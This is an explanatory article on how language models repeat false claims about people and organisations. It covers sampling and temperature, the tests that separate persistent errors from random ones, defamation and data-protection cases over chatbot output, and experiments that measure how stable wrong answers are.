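# Persistent false claims about people and organisations in language models, and how to find them at scale

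## What makes a false claim about an entity persistent

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a lot of text, that produces new text one small piece at a time. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up other people, firms, charities and schools. Some of the answers are false. Many false answers don't recur when the user asks again, but others recur every time, whoever asks, and some of the people they concern have gone to court over them.

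In an invented example, a company called Corvane Instruments makes tide gauges, and its founding deed lists a single founder, Marta Oduya. A tester asks two language models who founded the company, ten times each. The first model answers "Daniel Whitcombe" every time. The second gives seven different names. One wrong name appears three times, another wrong name appears twice, and five names, including Oduya's, appear once each.

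The second model's wrong names are *random errors*, false statements that change when someone asks the question again or rewords it. Whitcombe looks like a *persistent false claim*, a false statement about an entity that a model repeats across samples and rewordings of the question. An *entity* is a particular named thing, here mainly a person or an organisation, and a *sample* is one answer drawn from a model. The tester has used only one wording so far, and so has not yet checked whether Whitcombe persists across rewordings.

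*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a real pair much like this one. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model wrongly answered the same multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version switched between answers, while the other always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark that poses the question once would score the two alike, but the errors need different remedies. A measure of the model's uncertainty can flag the inconsistent error, whereas the consistent one needs a check against outside facts or better training data. Ganesh and colleagues also count a correct answer as random if it depends on the wording, so the second model in the earlier example would earn no credit for naming Oduya once.

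### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question gets different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

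Suppose a model gives "Daniel Whitcombe" a probability of 0.6 and one other name 0.4, treating each full name as a single token. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely name, so a tester who asked ten times would see Whitcombe every time and might think the claim perfectly persistent. At temperature 1 the chance of ten Whitcombes in a row would be about 0.6 per cent. A tester who repeats a question at temperature 0 therefore learns which answer is most likely, but very little about how much more likely it is than the alternatives.

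Even at temperature 0, a model can answer the same prompt with different text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and his colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace: 992 had "Queens, New York" and 8 had "New York City". This happened because the server handles requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of some additions, which changes the rounding. Once the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical. Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions don't contradict each other. Anyone who counts how often a model repeats a claim has to compare what the answers mean, because comparing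 their wording would count these two as a disagreement.

Users of the newest commercial models often cannot set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of software documentation, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that include the setting. Gemini silently ignores it, as does DeepSeek when it reasons before answering. But a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning is off. Silently ignoring the setting is worse for research than rejecting the request, because a tester may report results "at temperature 0" that the provider generated at a different temperature.

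### Three tests

A claim counts as a persistent false claim only if it concerns an identified entity, contradicts a named source, and recurs across samples and rewordings.

The first step is to establish which entity a claim is about, because a claim about nobody in particular is neither true nor false. The usual difficulty is that different entities share a name. For example, two women might be called Anna Keller, one a notary and the other a dentist who lost her licence in 2015. "Anna Keller lost her licence in 2015" is true of the dentist but a serious falsehood about the notary. If the tester typed only the name, nobody can tell which woman the answer describes, and an audit might record a false claim where there is none. Including a profession, town or year of birth in the question usually shows which woman is meant. If the model still attributes the dentist's history to the notary,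 it has made a real error.

The opposite problem is one entity appearing under several names. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, collected millions of statements from the model GPT-4o-mini and found the river Elbe under five variants of its name. Three entries gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. A tester who matches entities by name alone would not notice that these entries contradict each other about the same river. To merge duplicate entries for people, Hu and colleagues compared only entries with the same birth date, and merged two if their names were close in meaning and 30 per cent of their statements matched exactly. This rule requires a birth date, which may not be published anywhere for an obscure person.

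The second test, contradiction by a named source, separates false claims from those that merely lack support, and lets someone else repeat the check. Much of this checking relies on *triples*, facts written as subject, relation and object. Hu and colleagues give the example (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize), and the invented company's deed would yield (Corvane Instruments, founded by, Marta Oduya). A *knowledge base* is a large store of facts used as the reference. Hu and colleagues count about 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements in Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. Wikipedia, which is running text, can serve the same purpose.

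With triples, a program can compare the object in the model's answer with the object in the reference. Different objects don't always contradict each other. A person has one date of birth but may hold many awards, and a company may have several founders. Naming Whitcombe as a founder contradicts the deed only because the deed lists Oduya as the sole founder. An answer that names last year's chief executive may also have been true when the model's training data ended.

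A claim's absence from a knowledge base proves even less about whether it is false. Hu and colleagues compared 41 of GPT-4o-mini's triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush with Wikidata, and more than ten were missing from it. One of the missing triples correctly stated that he was affiliated with the US government, while another gave a count of his children that was off by one. A checker therefore could not tell whether a triple was true or false from its absence alone.

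The difficulty is greater for entities less famous than Bush, especially those in the *long tail*, the many entities about which little has been written, such as local firms, minor officials and most private individuals. Hu and colleagues note that evidence for or against a long-tail fact is hard to find. A claim that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts is *unverifiable*, and it fails the second test however often a model repeats it. Some unverifiable claims are surely false, but the test excludes them because nobody can yet show which ones.

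The third test, recurrence, requires a false claim to recur both across repeated samples and across different wordings of the question, but studies often check only one of these. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* by sampling a single question repeatedly. The model answers once at temperature 0 and fifteen more times at temperature 0.5. If all sixteen answers mean the same thing and are wrong, the error is self-consistent. Two answers mean the same thing if each logically implies the other. The definition does not require the error to recur when the question is reworded.

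A wrong answer that survives sixteen samples may still depend on how the question is worded. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase, but a model can also answer wrongly and then get the paraphrase right. For Corvane, the tester might ask who founded the company, who set it up, and whose idea it was to start it. "Did Daniel Whitcombe found Corvane?" would be a poor rewording because it supplies the answer under test. Each study has to decide and state how many samples and rewordings are enough, and whether one different answer means the claim is not persistent.

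A model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so repetition cannot replace checking the source. Agreement between answers deserves particular suspicion in models that reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn independently were more likely to match with reasoning on. The questions were mathematical problems and multiple-choice tests, so the size of the effect for facts about people is unknown. Users cannot turn reasoning off in some current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

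### The dispute over "belief"

Persistent false claims are loosely called "false beliefs", but researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare model only predicts sequences of words. He argued that a simple question-answering system built on it does not properly have beliefs either, because it cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, but he did not rule out that some richer system could have them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing mental states to models in a modest sense, much as people ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing those beliefs are identical to human ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for calling an internal state a belief, including accuracy, coherence and use. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior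 in Language Models*, asked models sixteen differently framed questions about each of many uncertain cases, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test. A single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well for highly capable models but poorly for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether such predictive success is what belief consists in. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found lines of conversation that led models to withdraw even elementary truths. They also leave open whether models have beliefs.

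Most of these accounts require more than repetition. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false facts into models and tested whether the models used them in related tasks, maintained them when challenged, and represented them internally like true statements. One model, trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law, applied that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether this model "believed" the law but easy to check whether its answers to a given set of questions repeated it, and the second question is more pressing for a company whose founder is misnamed. Ganesh and colleagues chose operational terms for a similar reason, to avoid claims about what a model "knows". The term "persistent false claim" therefore implies nothing about tasks nobody has tested. For example, a model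 that always names Whitcombe as founder when asked may still write a sound company history that doesn't mention him.

### A model alone and a product with search

The same sentence about Whitcombe can come from two kinds of system. One is a model answering from its *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. The other is a product that also searches the web and gives the model the pages it finds before the model answers. People blur the two in ordinary speech. Shanahan (2024) observes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that they use "large language model" both for the mathematical function that predicts the next token and for the chatbot built around it.

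The remedy for Corvane depends on where the false name comes from. If it comes from the weights, the developer has to retrain the model or correct its output. If it comes from an old trade article that the search keeps finding, correcting the article may remove the claim overnight without any change to the model. To investigate the source, a tester can ask the model the same questions with search switched off and read the pages that the product cites. If the false name appears both with and without search, the cause is still uncertain, because the trade article may also have been in the training data.

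Search can change which errors are persistent. Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages that a program had selected from a fixed copy of Wikipedia by matching words. The models then answered more questions correctly in every wording. Among the remaining errors, many persistent ones became random, and a smaller number of random ones became persistent. The researchers traced much of the new randomness to retrieval, where rewordings of one question brought up different documents. These proportions may not hold for a commercial product, which uses a different engine to search the live and far larger web. A finding about the model alone still needs a fresh test on the product, and a screenshot of a chatbot's answer may not show whether a false claim came from the model or from its search results.

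## False claims reported by the people they concern

Since 2023, people and companies have taken false statements by AI products to lawyers, regulators and courts. The resulting documents often give the product, the date and the exact words, and sometimes the developer's reply. Lawyers write them to show who is liable, not to measure how a model behaves, so a reader usually has to infer from a few dates whether a false statement persisted. Most cases have not reached trial. When a defendant in an American court asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it could support a valid legal claim.

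### Claims documented on one occasion

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, objected to ChatGPT's answer that he had gone to prison for his part in a bribery scandal. Hood was the whistleblower. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes that draws on Reuters and the *Canberra Times*, reports that Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the answer, but that by February 2024 he had given up the idea of suing, mainly because of the cost. No court examined how often ChatGPT repeated the claim. ChatGPT generally answered without searching the web in early 2023, so the error probably came from the model's weights. The model seems to have correctly associated Hood with the scandal but got his role wrong.

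A product that searches the web can make the same kind of mistake even after retrieving a page. According to the news site The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes that he had only reported on.

*Walters v. OpenAI* rests on a single conversation. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint contained no such accusation. The journalist asked for the summary repeatedly, according to the ABA Journal, but repeated requests within one conversation are not independent samples, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. He was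 also asking about a particular document, so the conversation gives little indication of what ChatGPT would have answered if asked who Walters was.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. As Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) explain, the judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed it. She also found no negligence and no proven damage. By mid-November 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal.

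Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three sons who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It described him as a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed with the Norwegian data protection authority, describes the story as completely false, although the hometown and number of sons were right and the age gap was close.

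The source of this mixture is unclear. noyb states that OpenAI added web search only after Holmen had last asked the question, so the answer he received presumably didn't come from a misread web page. noyb also found no murder case connected with his name in newspaper archives, which makes confusion with a namesake less likely. But Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb did not publish the whole exchange, so some of the true details might have come from his own messages. noyb told The Decoder that other accounts had produced the same claim, but shared no evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce the claim with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The false claim about Holmen is grave, but the public evidence does not yet show that it is persistent.

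### Claims that reappeared

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes these cancellations, while Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes an output in which the company was "currently facing" such a lawsuit. A strict comparison of meanings would separate the two claims, but both include the damaging falsehood that the state sued Wolf River for deceiving customers.

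The product was AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and places above its ordinary search results. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes Wolf River's allegation that none of the websites cited in the overviews reported any such lawsuit. If that is right, correcting a web page would not have helped. The origin of the claim would still be unclear, because the model could have misread the cited pages or added the claim from its weights.

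The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. Google moved the case to federal court too late, so a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that Wolf River's lawyers put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint. We found no later ruling on the merits.

A German case shows more clearly how such an error arises, because the judges compared the overview with the pages behind it. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered what Google had displayed about the publisher behind the online shop Verlagshaus24. The publisher submitted evidence of overviews from 20 and 26 January 2026. Both connected the shop with scams, but the first accused the firm of changing its name often, and the second accused it of billing people for "premium gold packages" after phone calls. The publisher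 said that a third search on 10 February, eight days after its lawyers had written to Google, produced a largely similar text.

The judges found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other firms whose conduct the overviews described. The page listed first as a source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher. Google replied that reviews and forum posts contained complaints about the publisher's subscriptions and customer service, so parts of the text may have had some support. The false part came from attributing other firms' conduct to the publisher, the same confusion as in the example of the two women called Anna Keller.

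The January searches combined the shop's name with the German word for "scam". This was a leading query, and both overviews began with "yes". Ordinary users were likely to search for the same thing, though, because Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The judgment doesn't record what a neutral search for the shop would have produced.

The longest interval between two reports of the same claim, nearly thirteen months, appears in *Keene v. Google*. James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, summarises the amended complaint he filed in October 2026. Keene alleges that in late May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia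 article contained nothing of the kind. On 15 June 2026, an AI Overview allegedly described him as serving the same sentence in a North Carolina prison.

Keene's later allegations are about other statements. In July 2026 an overview allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in late September two more allegedly called him a drug "kingpin" and said he had a conviction involving weapons. He denies selling guns, facing any weapons charge or being a kingpin. His complaint describes false statements continuing into September 2026, but it dates the life-sentence claim only to May 2025 and June 2026. Nobody outside Google knows whether that claim persisted between those dates or disappeared and came back. Keene also names people who, he alleges, saw the same or similar results, which would be evidence that the false statements were repeated across users.

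Confusion between two people is a plausible explanation here too. *Black Bird* is about Keene's efforts to draw a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, and Google's system may have attributed that man's sentence to Keene. Either a misread page or a confused association in the model's weights could have caused this. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that the case could go forward. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

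Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, alleges the largest number of false statements. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. According to his complaint, Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist in 2023, and he alerted the company publicly that December. Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024. Starbuck sent Google's legal department two further notices in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 outputs dated after those notices, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

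Those 22 outputs look like a mixture of persistent and random errors. The claim that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears on four dates. Nine of the outputs concern sexual misconduct, but the accusers and circumstances vary. The accusers are at least eight women in one answer, a teenager from a youth group in another, and women in the music industry in a third. A claim that he shot a man in the leg appears once. Whether the accusations of sexual misconduct count as one persistent claim or several random errors depends on how much detail an auditor requires two answers to share, though a person's reputation may suffer just as much either way.

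The list also lacks some facts that a tester would need. Adams uses "Google AI" for all the products involved, including Bard, Gemini and Gemma, so her opinion doesn't show which model produced which output. The list gives neither the questions nor the number of times Starbuck received an accurate answer. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. The prompts would help to settle that dispute. Starbuck also alleges that the sources Google's models cited for their claims were invented. If true, this would suggest that the claims came from the models themselves rather than from misread search results.

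In his complaint, he alleges that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, and that Google's own AI "admitted" this figure. Adams let it stand because it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and reported the figure correctly, which is all that Delaware law requires at this stage. The figure is almost worthless as evidence of frequency, because a chatbot can also invent statistics about itself.

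Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot also said he was at the Capitol riot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions that suit, which the parties settled in August 2025. If both companies' models made the claim without prompting, a shared outside source probably encouraged it, such as text used to train both. Leading questions from the same user could also explain the match.

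### Corrections, filters and checks

American defamation law gives plaintiffs a reason to record false answers that continue after a warning. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer the journalist received would probably be false. Starbuck and Keene both allege that they warned Google beforehand. The law gives them no reason to record correct answers, so their complaints cannot show how often the false claim appears.

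Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires whoever processes personal data to keep them accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify errors without delay, under Article 5(1)(d). On Holmen's behalf, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model, meaning train it further, until its results about him were accurate. It also suggested a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template. OpenAI's published terms warn that outputs may not accurately reflect real people because machine learning is probabilistic, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the company cannot comply.

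The Irish data protection authority has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026. Companies cannot use the regulation against claims about themselves, because it protects only natural persons. The Munich publisher instead relied on a German right that protects a company's reputation.

OpenAI reportedly used two remedies in response to Hood. According to 報新聞, the newer version of ChatGPT described him differently, while the older version displayed an error message when someone asked about him. A name filter would produce such an error. This is separate software that stops the answer when a listed name appears in the conversation. It can work within hours and needs no retraining, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A filter that matches only the name also blocks true statements and affects everyone who shares that name. If OpenAI listed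 "Anna Keller" to protect the notary, users couldn't get answers about the dentist either.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, rejects this kind of remedy. She told The Decoder that companies cannot simply hide false information from users while still processing it internally. Filters can also mislead auditors. A blocked answer contains no false claim, so an audit that counts false claims would score the filter as a complete success. The same model might still make the claim in a product without the filter, or when a question identifies Hood by his office instead of his name.

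Google's responses varied. In the Munich case, it replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address the lawyers had used, directed them to an online form, and asked for more information three weeks later. The overview eventually changed, and a later version expressly warned readers not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious firm. Google argued that this removed any danger of repetition. The judges still granted most of the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and noted that Google could have checked its text against the source pages. Google told Xpert.Digital that it intends to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). Keene alleges that Google apologised to him privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI, yet the claim about a life sentence reappeared the following June.

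There has been little checking of whether corrections worked. OpenAI told the BBC (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*) that the answer about Holmen came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb suggested only that web search might make a repeat less likely. The closest thing to an independent check is The Decoder's failed attempts to reproduce the claim, but the claim's absence from a newer version's answers doesn't show whether the older version made it persistently.

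A few correct answers are weak evidence that a false claim is gone, even when the model version is the same. If a model still makes the claim in one answer out of five, someone who asks five times in separate conversations has about a 33 per cent chance of never seeing it. Asking fourteen times brings that chance below 5 per cent. The test has to be repeated after each change to the model or the search index. The company concerned has not published a check of this kind in any of these cases.

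### Who complains

These cases show that AI products make false and damaging claims about real people and firms, but the evidence of harm varies from case to case. The Munich court held that the overviews violated the publisher's rights. Wolf River alleges large losses, which no court has yet tested. The Georgia court found that Walters had not proved any damage.

The people and firms who complained are an unusual group. They first had to discover the false claims about them. Holmen did so by asking ChatGPT, and Wolf River heard from former customers, but a job applicant rejected by an employer who consulted a chatbot may never learn why. They also needed money or help to pursue a complaint. Hood stopped because of the cost, whereas noyb took up Holmen's case. Several were already well known, and OpenAI called Walters a nationally known public figure in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of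 Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Private individuals and small organisations are probably much less common in court cases than in chatbots' answers.

Legal cases cover only some of the people affected and only some kinds of false claims. Defamation requires damage to someone's reputation, so nearly every case involves an accusation of crime or fraud. A false claim about who founded a company, such as the claim that Daniel Whitcombe founded Corvane Instruments, would rarely be grounds for a lawsuit, even if a model repeated it to thousands of users. Settlements further limit the evidence, because the parties need not publish what they learned about the cause of the false claim.

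PPC Land counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in about two years. The count includes only people who discovered a claim, thought it worth fighting and found a lawyer, so dividing it by the number of people users ask about would not give an error rate. A list of lawsuits also can't support the statistical methods needed to estimate how many cases go unreported. Measuring an error rate requires choosing people and organisations without regard to who complained, asking about each one repeatedly, and recording correct answers as well as false ones.

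## Experiments that ask the same question many times

To measure how reliably a model names Daniel Whitcombe as the founder of Corvane Instruments, a tester can follow five steps.

1. Fix the question. The tester identifies the company, names the source that settles the answer, and records the model version, the settings and whether search is on.
2. Write several rewordings that keep the meaning and don't supply the answer.
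3. Put each wording to the model several times, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Group the answers by meaning. "Daniel Whitcombe" and "a Mr D. Whitcombe set it up" belong together, while refusals and "I don't know" form a separate group.
5. Report the share of answers that give the commonest wrong name, both overall and for each wording.

The overall share can hide differences between wordings. Suppose the tester uses five wordings six times each and gets Whitcombe in 25 of the 30 answers, or 83 per cent. He might appear five times out of six under every wording, or every time under four wordings and only once under the fifth. In the second case, something about the fifth wording usually keeps him out of the answer.

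### What fifteen identical answers show

Suppose the tester asks a question 15 times in the same wording and the model answers Whitcombe every time. If the model gives his name with probability *p* each time, and the samples are independent, the chance of this result is *p*¹⁵, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.82. At any lower rate, 15 matching answers would occur less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above about 82 per cent.

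If a model makes a claim in ten out of ten answers, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it makes the claim more than 74 per cent of the time. For 14 out of 15 answers, the figure is 72 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95 per cent takes 59 answers in a row that all make the claim.

The bound applies only to the wording, temperature and model version that the tester used. A tester who took another hundred samples of "Who founded Corvane Instruments?" would learn nothing about how the model answers "Whose idea was Corvane Instruments?" The same arithmetic would work for rewordings if the tester could draw them at random from everything users type. In practice, testers write their own rewordings, which tend to resemble each other.

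The bound also assumes that the tester chose the question before seeing the answers. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 false claims, each of which the model makes 70 per cent of the time. About five of them will score 15 out of 15 by luck. An auditor who picks out the perfect scores should therefore retest those claims with fresh samples.

### Changing the prompt

Ganesh and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changes when the prompt changes but the question stays the same, an effect they call prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 open models from six families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They took the option each model rated most probable as its answer, so any change came from the prompt and not from random sampling.

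They used two measures. *Ambiguity* describes a whole benchmark. For each question *k*, let *d*ₖ be 1 if any two prompts lead to different answers, and 0 if every prompt leads to the same one. For *n* questions,

ambiguity = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.

*Self-consistency* describes a single question. It is the probability that two prompts chosen at random lead to the same answer:

self-consistency = 1 − Pr(answer to prompt *i* ≠ answer to prompt *j*).

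Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If 18 of 20 prompts lead to one answer and the other two lead to another, self-consistency is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the answer counts as stable. A split of 17 to 3 gives about 0.75, which is too low. Ambiguity is a much stricter measure, because one different answer among the 20 makes the question ambiguous. Their nearest equivalent to a persistent false claim is a stable wrong answer, which they call a "prompt-agnostic error".

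Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in ambiguity. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and shuffling the options hardly changed their accuracy. But the Llama 2 model changed its answer to about 61 per cent of the questions, and the Llama 3 model to about 31 per cent. Accuracy stayed level because each model gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

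These figures also give a minimum for the share of questions with persistent errors. Llama 3 gave the same answer after every shuffle to 69 per cent of the questions. Its average accuracy was 35 per cent, so it can have been right every time on at most 35 per cent of them. It therefore chose the same wrong answer every time on at least 34 per cent. The same subtraction for Llama 2 gives a minimum of 5 per cent. The table also applies it to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

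| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong answer every time (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-HALT | Llama 2 13B Chat | 35% | 61% | 5% |
| Med-HALT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% | 17% | 44% |

Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, and Ganesh and colleagues think this is because the benchmark was designed to collect falsehoods that are common on the web. One of Llama 3's stable errors was to choose Rosa Parks when asked who was the first to refuse to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but Parks's story is far better known.

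Part of the difference between the benchmarks may come from how the researchers tested each one. For TruthfulQA, they only reordered six example questions that preceded the real one. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, so a model that tends to pick the first option regardless of its content would look inconsistent. Comparing two models on the same benchmark is safer.

A stable "error" can also be a fault in the benchmark. On a TruthfulQA question about Americans who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Llama 3 consistently chose the option with Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi. The benchmark marks this wrong and accepts Feynman and Albert Michelson. But Fermi, who was born in Italy, became a US citizen, and Michelson was also born abroad, in Prussia.

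### What retrieval and detectors respond to

One of Ganesh and colleagues' examples shows how retrieval can turn a persistent error into a random one. Without the Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 usually chose a sentence stating that Tarracino, a bar owner celebrated in a Jimmy Buffett song, retired in 1992. The correct year was 1989, but the search found the document containing it for only some paraphrases. The model switched to the correct year only when it received that document, so self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. In another case, the model had usually been right without the passages, and adding irrelevant ones made its answers less consistent.

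There is strong evidence that retrieval caused the new inconsistency on Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark made from Wikipedia sentences. Paraphrasing the question changed which documents were retrieved for about 70 to 75 per cent of the questions with random answers, but for only about 45 per cent of those with stable wrong answers. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, the documents changed for most questions in every category, so retrieval explains less of the inconsistency there.

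Ganesh and colleagues also examined four scores that researchers use to detect errors, including the probability a model assigns to its own answer and the probability that it says "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then those of stable and unstable answers. They used a statistical test to check whether each difference was in the same direction across the 16 models.

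Across three benchmarks, the four scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where stable errors are common, none of the scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers. The scores are more closely related to consistency than to correctness, though they carried some information about correctness on the other two benchmarks. The tests compare averages, so they don't show how well a score would sort individual answers.

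The models in this study are old and small by current standards. The newest is Llama 3 and the largest has 30 billion parameters. The multiple-choice format also differs from how people use language models. A model that picks from a list can't invent a founder for Corvane, and the list includes the correct name. Ganesh and colleagues avoided free-text answers because they would have needed another language model to assess them, called a *judge model*, and its mistakes would have mixed with those of the model being tested.

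### Drawing many samples of confident errors

The first phase of training produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and judgements about which answers are better. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training makes confident errors much more common.

One paper tested five base models, and the assistants built from them, on 22,267 questions that required short written answers. The questions came from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata triples, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. An error counted as confident if the probabilities of its tokens averaged at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the assistants made between 560 and 2,061. Each assistant made roughly 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. These ratios are approximate because the paper's tables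 disagree on some counts. For example, Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another.

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be real falsehoods, including the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

The researchers then took 1,000 confident errors from two assistants and drew ten new samples for each question at several temperatures.

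| Temperature | Same wrong entity, Mistral-7B | Same wrong entity, Qwen3-8B | Correct entity, Mistral-7B | Correct entity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

At higher temperatures, the model named the wrong entity less often, but it rarely named the correct one instead. Most of the new answers were other errors or incoherent text. A tester who saw the answers vary at temperature 1 might wrongly conclude that the model was close to the truth.

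The percentages for the wrong entity are ambiguous. Huang and colleagues describe the 68.4 per cent as a share of the sampled answers in one place and as a share of the errors in another. The first reading would mean that a typical error came back in about seven samples out of ten, and the second that about seven errors in ten came back reliably. The selection rule fits the second reading better, because a four-token answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.95 should recur at least 81 per cent of the time at temperature 1, well above the 44 and 50 per cent in the table.

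On either reading, the figures cover only errors that the researchers chose for their high confidence, so they don't show what proportion of all errors persist. The researchers also kept the wording of each question the same. The experiment therefore shows that these errors persist when a question is repeated, but it didn't test whether they persist when the question is reworded.

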